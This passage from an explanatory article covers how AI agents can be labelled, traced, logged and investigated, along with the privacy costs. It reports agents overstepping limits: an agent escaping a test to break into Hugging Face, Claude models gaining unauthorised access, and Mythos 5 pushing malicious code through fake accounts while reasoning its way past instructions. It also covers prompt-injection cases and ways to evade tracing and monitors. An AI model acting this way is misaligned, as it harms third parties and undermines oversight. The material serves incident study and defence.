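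The proposal suits shops and booking sites, which profit from an agent's visit, better than sites that depend on advertising. It does not help anyone trace a scammer. But because it is a voluntary standard, it spares small websites and independent developers most of the costs of an ID system.

### Labels under the EU's AI Act

European law may lead to some identification of agents even without agreement among websites. Article 50 of the AI Act requires AI systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and companies to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Chan (2025), in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, argued that the marking duty probably covers what agents do as well as what they write. The Act includes "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments" among an AI system's outputs, and he considers a purchase or a social media "like" such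 a decision.

Chan proposed that companies label their agents' web requests and browser actions, and sign the labels so that others can verify them. A label could also include a code for the company and a pseudonymous tag for the user. A social network could then report an abusive agent to the company without learning the user's name. Chan admits that such labels are "extremely easy" to remove, since a user who can edit a request can delete the label. He responds that people may start to reject unlabelled communications, for example by refusing phone calls that carry no label from a known contact.

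The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published in July 2026, give the marking duty a narrower scope than Chan does. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*, the duty covers an agent's actions when they lead to AI-generated content that people can perceive, but not the steps in between. So a comment that an agent posts would need a mark, but its request for a list of flight prices probably would not.

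Chan had written that Article 50 does not require that people be told whose AI system they are dealing with. But according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the guidelines require an agent in contact with people to disclose both that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. This comes close to identity binding, although the agent's statement proves nothing unless somebody can check it.

Chan wrote his brief to influence a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the law. Companies that follow the code can cite this as evidence that they comply with parts of Article 50, which gives them a reason to adopt a common standard. It is too early to know how well this works. Most of the duties began on 2 August 2026, and Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* notes that generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output.

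### Tracing agents without registering them

IDs and labels work only if someone attaches them before anything goes wrong. Chocron and colleagues start from the harm and work backwards. In one of their examples, from 2026, an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could see the attack, and OpenAI could see that something odd had happened in its test, but Hugging Face could not tell from the traffic whom to contact. The companies connected the two events only when their investigations met.

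One method for identifying an agent requires an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, to work with the company that hosts the agent's language model. The authority places distinctive content where the agent will read it, then asks the company to search its logs from a narrow period for that content. A match leads to a customer's account. The method doesn't require agents to be registered in advance or their owners to cooperate.

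If the owner isn't trying to hide, a random reference code is enough. A scammer could remove the code by having software rewrite every incoming message, so against scammers the authority plants a secret combination of ordinary features that survive rewording, such as the caller's mood or a habit of speech. In one test on synthetic conversations, the researchers planted five features from a list of 30 and counted a match if the detector found at least three. The detector identified 96.4% of the marked conversations. General rephrasing reduced this to 83.1%, and an adversary who knew the list and rewrote every feature on it reduced it to 19.2%.

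Planting nine features worked better. In a separate test of the same attack, the detector still found 84.7% of the conversations. The rewriting also doubled the length of the messages and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers, which a scammer might need.

False matches are a bigger problem. The five-feature test wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked conversations. In a hypothetical search period with 100,000 unmarked conversations, that would be about 1,500 false matches. A stricter setting cuts the rate to 0.2%, or about 200 conversations, but misses roughly a fifth of the marked ones. Chocron and colleagues intend the result as a ranked list for people to review, so a match would be only a lead.

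The method can find the account behind an agent that would never have shown an ID, provided that the agent is still active and the authority can put something where the agent will read it. An ID could help a bank decide whether to accept a payment, but this method can't, because the search begins only after somebody reports harm. Chocron and colleagues also exclude agents whose owners run the language model on their own hardware, because no outside company has logs to search. A service can still slow or refuse such an agent for lacking an ID, but only if the service can tell that it is an agent.

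## Investigating harm, undoing it and protecting privacy

Investigators who find the account behind an agent know whom to question, but not why the agent did what it did. To learn that, they need a record of its activity, and a more complete record reveals more about the agent's user.

### Monitoring and logging

A deployer can monitor an agent as it works without keeping any record. In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues compare real-time monitoring to the filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message without anyone saving the chat. Some cloud companies that offered language models to businesses already checked for abuse but kept no logs, or kept them only briefly (72 hours in Google's case).

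Monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted tools, because there is little time to judge each action. If an agent breaks a rule, the deployer can pause the agent until the user confirms the action, as a bank does with a suspicious payment. Collusion is harder to catch, because a price increase that is normal for one agent may be a sign of collusion when a hundred agents make it together. To detect this, a monitoring system has to compare agents, which requires keeping some record of what each has done.

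Investigators can use activity logs, which record some of an agent's inputs and outputs, to answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and no other case of similar severity turned up.

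Anthropic could not have uncovered the January break-in in August without saved records. Most of the records it searched came from tests and training, so keeping them probably did little harm to its customers' privacy. Logs of what customers' agents do pose a greater privacy risk.

### Finding out why an agent caused harm

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, explain how investigators could use such records. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the crew's errors to working conditions, supervision and the airline's own practices. For agents, they look for three types of cause:

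- System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. They include the training data, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the software that connects the model to its user and tools.
- Contextual factors come from the particular use: the task, the available tools and the information that the agent encountered.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry that action out. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to classify behaviour, and do not assume that agents think as people do.

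To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about tools. Some of this is too sensitive to share widely, so Ezell and colleagues separate what an incident report should contain from what developers and deployers should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
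|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Everything that went into and came out of the model and its scaffolding, including the model's written reasoning, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Links to public documentation, the exact version and non-sensitive settings | Training and testing records, a list of changes between versions, and secure access to the version involved so that investigators can rerun the incident |
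| Tool information | What each tool is, what it lets the agent do and what it collects about the user | What the agent tried to do with the tool, how it got access, what came back, and the tool's state before and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart |

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her email. One message contains a prompt injection, and the agent sends her tax return to a stranger. The message and the agent's access to tax files it didn't need are contextual factors. One possible system factor is scaffolding that didn't screen incoming text or block files from being sent to an unknown address. Another is training that didn't teach the model to prioritise its user's instructions over text in an email.

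The cognitive error could be one of understanding, in which the agent mistook the planted text for a request from its user. It could also be one of decision-making, in which the agent recognised that the text came from someone else but obeyed it anyway.

The logs would show whether the email reached the model just before the transfer. The model's chain of thought, or written reasoning, might show which of the two errors it made, although this reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer. The list of changes could show that a recent update had weakened a filter, and the tool records would show how the agent got access to the tax files.

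EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's AI office assistant, 365 Copilot, shows how little anyone can conclude without such records. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied. They would also have needed more data to judge whether the fix was adequate.

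### The UK test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had much better records when one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026 an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

UK AISI had set agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute found no resulting harm, so in Ezell and colleagues' terms the event was probably a "hazard", something that could plausibly have led to an incident. Their framework covers both hazards and incidents.

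The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They had no monitoring designed for the test itself.

Investigators could establish the contextual factors fairly easily. The institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, which would count as a system factor. Simon Willison, a software developer, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions.

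The model's reasoning took more work to investigate. During the test, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied how far this explained the attack by recreating the incident from the stored transcript. To the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

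With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it attacked anyway in 3 of 25 runs. So a mistaken view of the maintainer cannot be the whole explanation.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid reason they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning".

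Under the framework, this is an error of understanding, and training that favours finishing the task may be a system factor behind it. The institute's researchers could not confirm this because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. They also could not verify that the model's written reasoning was accurate, though they consider that reasoning crucial to understanding the incident.

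It is also unclear whether newer models are safer. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's later models did so in at most 1%. But the later models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or this suspicion explains the improvement.

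The investigation supports the advice to keep complete logs and gives a reason not to rely on monitoring alone. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a separate incident at Anthropic in which the company's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. The UK institute is now adding real-time monitoring to its tests. It has also searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

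### Who has to report, and to whom

Public databases of AI incidents depend on news stories and voluntary submissions, so they rarely contain logs. Some developers are now legally required to report incidents. As The Paypers explained in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

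These laws differ in how much they require. California requires little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. In the EU, a voluntary code of practice commits companies to reconstruct the "chain of events" and analyse its root cause. Ezell and colleagues, who studied a draft of the code, point out that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or which records to use. Their framework is meant to fill that gap.

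A larger difference is in which events count. California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and the EU's also requires serious harm. The UK test would probably have fallen outside both, because a maintainer stopped the attack in time. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses to learn from them before anybody is hurt. The public knows about this near miss because the institute chose to disclose it.

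Even a published report may leave out what other researchers need. OpenAI released its own account of the break-in at Hugging Face, but a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complained that the account quoted almost none of the model's reasoning, unlike a report by METR, an independent evaluation group.

In the infrastructure paper, Chan and his co-authors suggest that agents could file reports too, because a deployer may not see the harm its agent does elsewhere. If its agent hijacks another agent by sending it a message, the deployer sees the message but not its effect. The second agent, or a third that deals with it, might notice the effect and report it. Such reports could also provide information about agents that people run on their own hardware, which no deployer can monitor.

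But agents can also write convincing false reports, and an attacker could use a flood of them to distract a regulator from a real incident. This worry seems realistic, since AI-written claims are now burdening some German social courts. Chan and his co-authors propose filtering reports and perhaps linking them to verified people. Elsewhere they warn that losing anonymity can discourage whistleblowers, so a strict identity check could keep out some of the most valuable reports. A credential that proves someone is a real person without revealing their name would reduce this problem.

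### Undoing what an agent has done

Banks already cancel fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. Chan and his co-authors want to extend such rollbacks to more of what agents do. Two people might let their agents trade on the condition that the sale is void if a neutral third party finds that one agent manipulated the other. A messaging service could withdraw a malicious message before it spreads to more agents.

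The UK test shows why cleaning up can matter even after an attack fails. One agent left accounts and other material online, and later agents found and used them. The institute worked with GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left.

Some harm, such as an injury caused by a robot, cannot be undone, and Chan and his co-authors accept that prevention or compensation would be better in such cases. They are less clear about data leaks, which they include among the unwanted actions that rollbacks might address. An email service could perhaps recall an unread message, but once a stranger has copied a leaked tax return, no rollback can make it private again.

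Rollbacks also burden other people. A shop can't easily predict demand if agents' orders may be cancelled at any time, and somebody has to review the rollback requests. Rollbacks also create a moral hazard, because developers have less reason to prevent mistakes that are easy to reverse, and users have less reason to supervise their agents. Chan and his co-authors suggest making users pay an insurance premium or part of each loss. But to set a fair premium, an insurer would need to know how often an agent fails, which requires records of what agents do.

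### What the records reveal about users

Chan and his co-authors raise the privacy objection to their own proposals. They note in the ID paper that an identifier by itself reveals nothing about its user, and that the danger comes from linking it to other records. If an agent booked an appointment at a cancer clinic, contacted a divorce lawyer and donated to a political party, showing the same ID each time, anyone who combined the three records could learn a great deal about its user. The times and details might be enough to identify that person.

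As people delegate more to agents, an agent's activity log comes closer to a record of its user's life. This log may also be easier to collect than a record of what people do for themselves, because one deployer sees everything the agent does. A government could force the deployer to hand over its records. Chan and his co-authors also consider asking the companies that rent out computing power to monitor large deployments of agents. They acknowledge that, because a few companies dominate this market, monitoring all their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

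Businesses could follow an agent's ID from site to site, as they already do with cookies, and then try to influence the agent instead of its user. An advertiser might persuade it to recommend a product, and a political campaign might use it to sway its user's vote. Services could also rank users by how risky their agents seem and unfairly turn some away.

Attackers could use leaked logs to find valuable targets. If they knew which websites an agent often visited, they could plant prompt injections there. Logs that a company kept to investigate such attacks could therefore help someone carry one out.

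Identity binding carries a further risk, even if an intermediary keeps the name secret. Chan and his co-authors warn that the mere threat of losing anonymity can endanger people's safety, deter whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. They conclude that identity binding may not be appropriate for every use of agents.

### Protecting privacy without losing the evidence

The visibility paper proposes collecting less information where the risk is lower. This conflicts with the needs of investigators more directly than the other privacy safeguards that Chan and his co-authors suggest. Ezell and Chan, who worked on both papers, recommend in the later one that developers and deployers store complete logs by default. Investigators can't recover details that were never recorded, and a use that looked harmless may later need investigating.

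As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a limited period, and for longer after an incident or when the stakes are high. In 2025 Anthropic's default for organisations was 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. A limited period seems reasonable for a stolen tax return, which the victim may discover quickly. It works less well for slow harms, such as bias in hiring, which may become apparent only after the deployer has deleted the logs. Some approved business customers have agreements that the deployer will store nothing, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible.

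Another proposal is to store the information but limit what people can see. A regulator could use aggregated figures to learn how often agents make large payments, but not to find out why one agent sent a file to a stranger. Removing names interferes less with an investigation, because investigators usually need the text of a malicious email, not the name of its recipient. But emails can identify a person even without a name, and heavier redaction might remove the sentence that misled the agent.

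Chan and his co-authors also suggest that investigators should have to show a compelling need, or get approval from an independent adjudicator, before they see records that identify a user. This suits investigators best because it keeps the evidence intact while letting fewer people read it. The UK investigation did something similar without an adjudicator. A few researchers at the institute and Anthropic read the full transcripts, and a larger group saw redacted versions. However, approval takes time, and it doesn't protect the records from a thief or a government that ignores the rules.

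Finally, users could place their records in a data trust, where they or their representatives decide who may use the records. This could obstruct an investigation if users had the final say, because a scammer would not agree to release incriminating logs. The representatives would therefore need the power to release a user's records without that user's consent.
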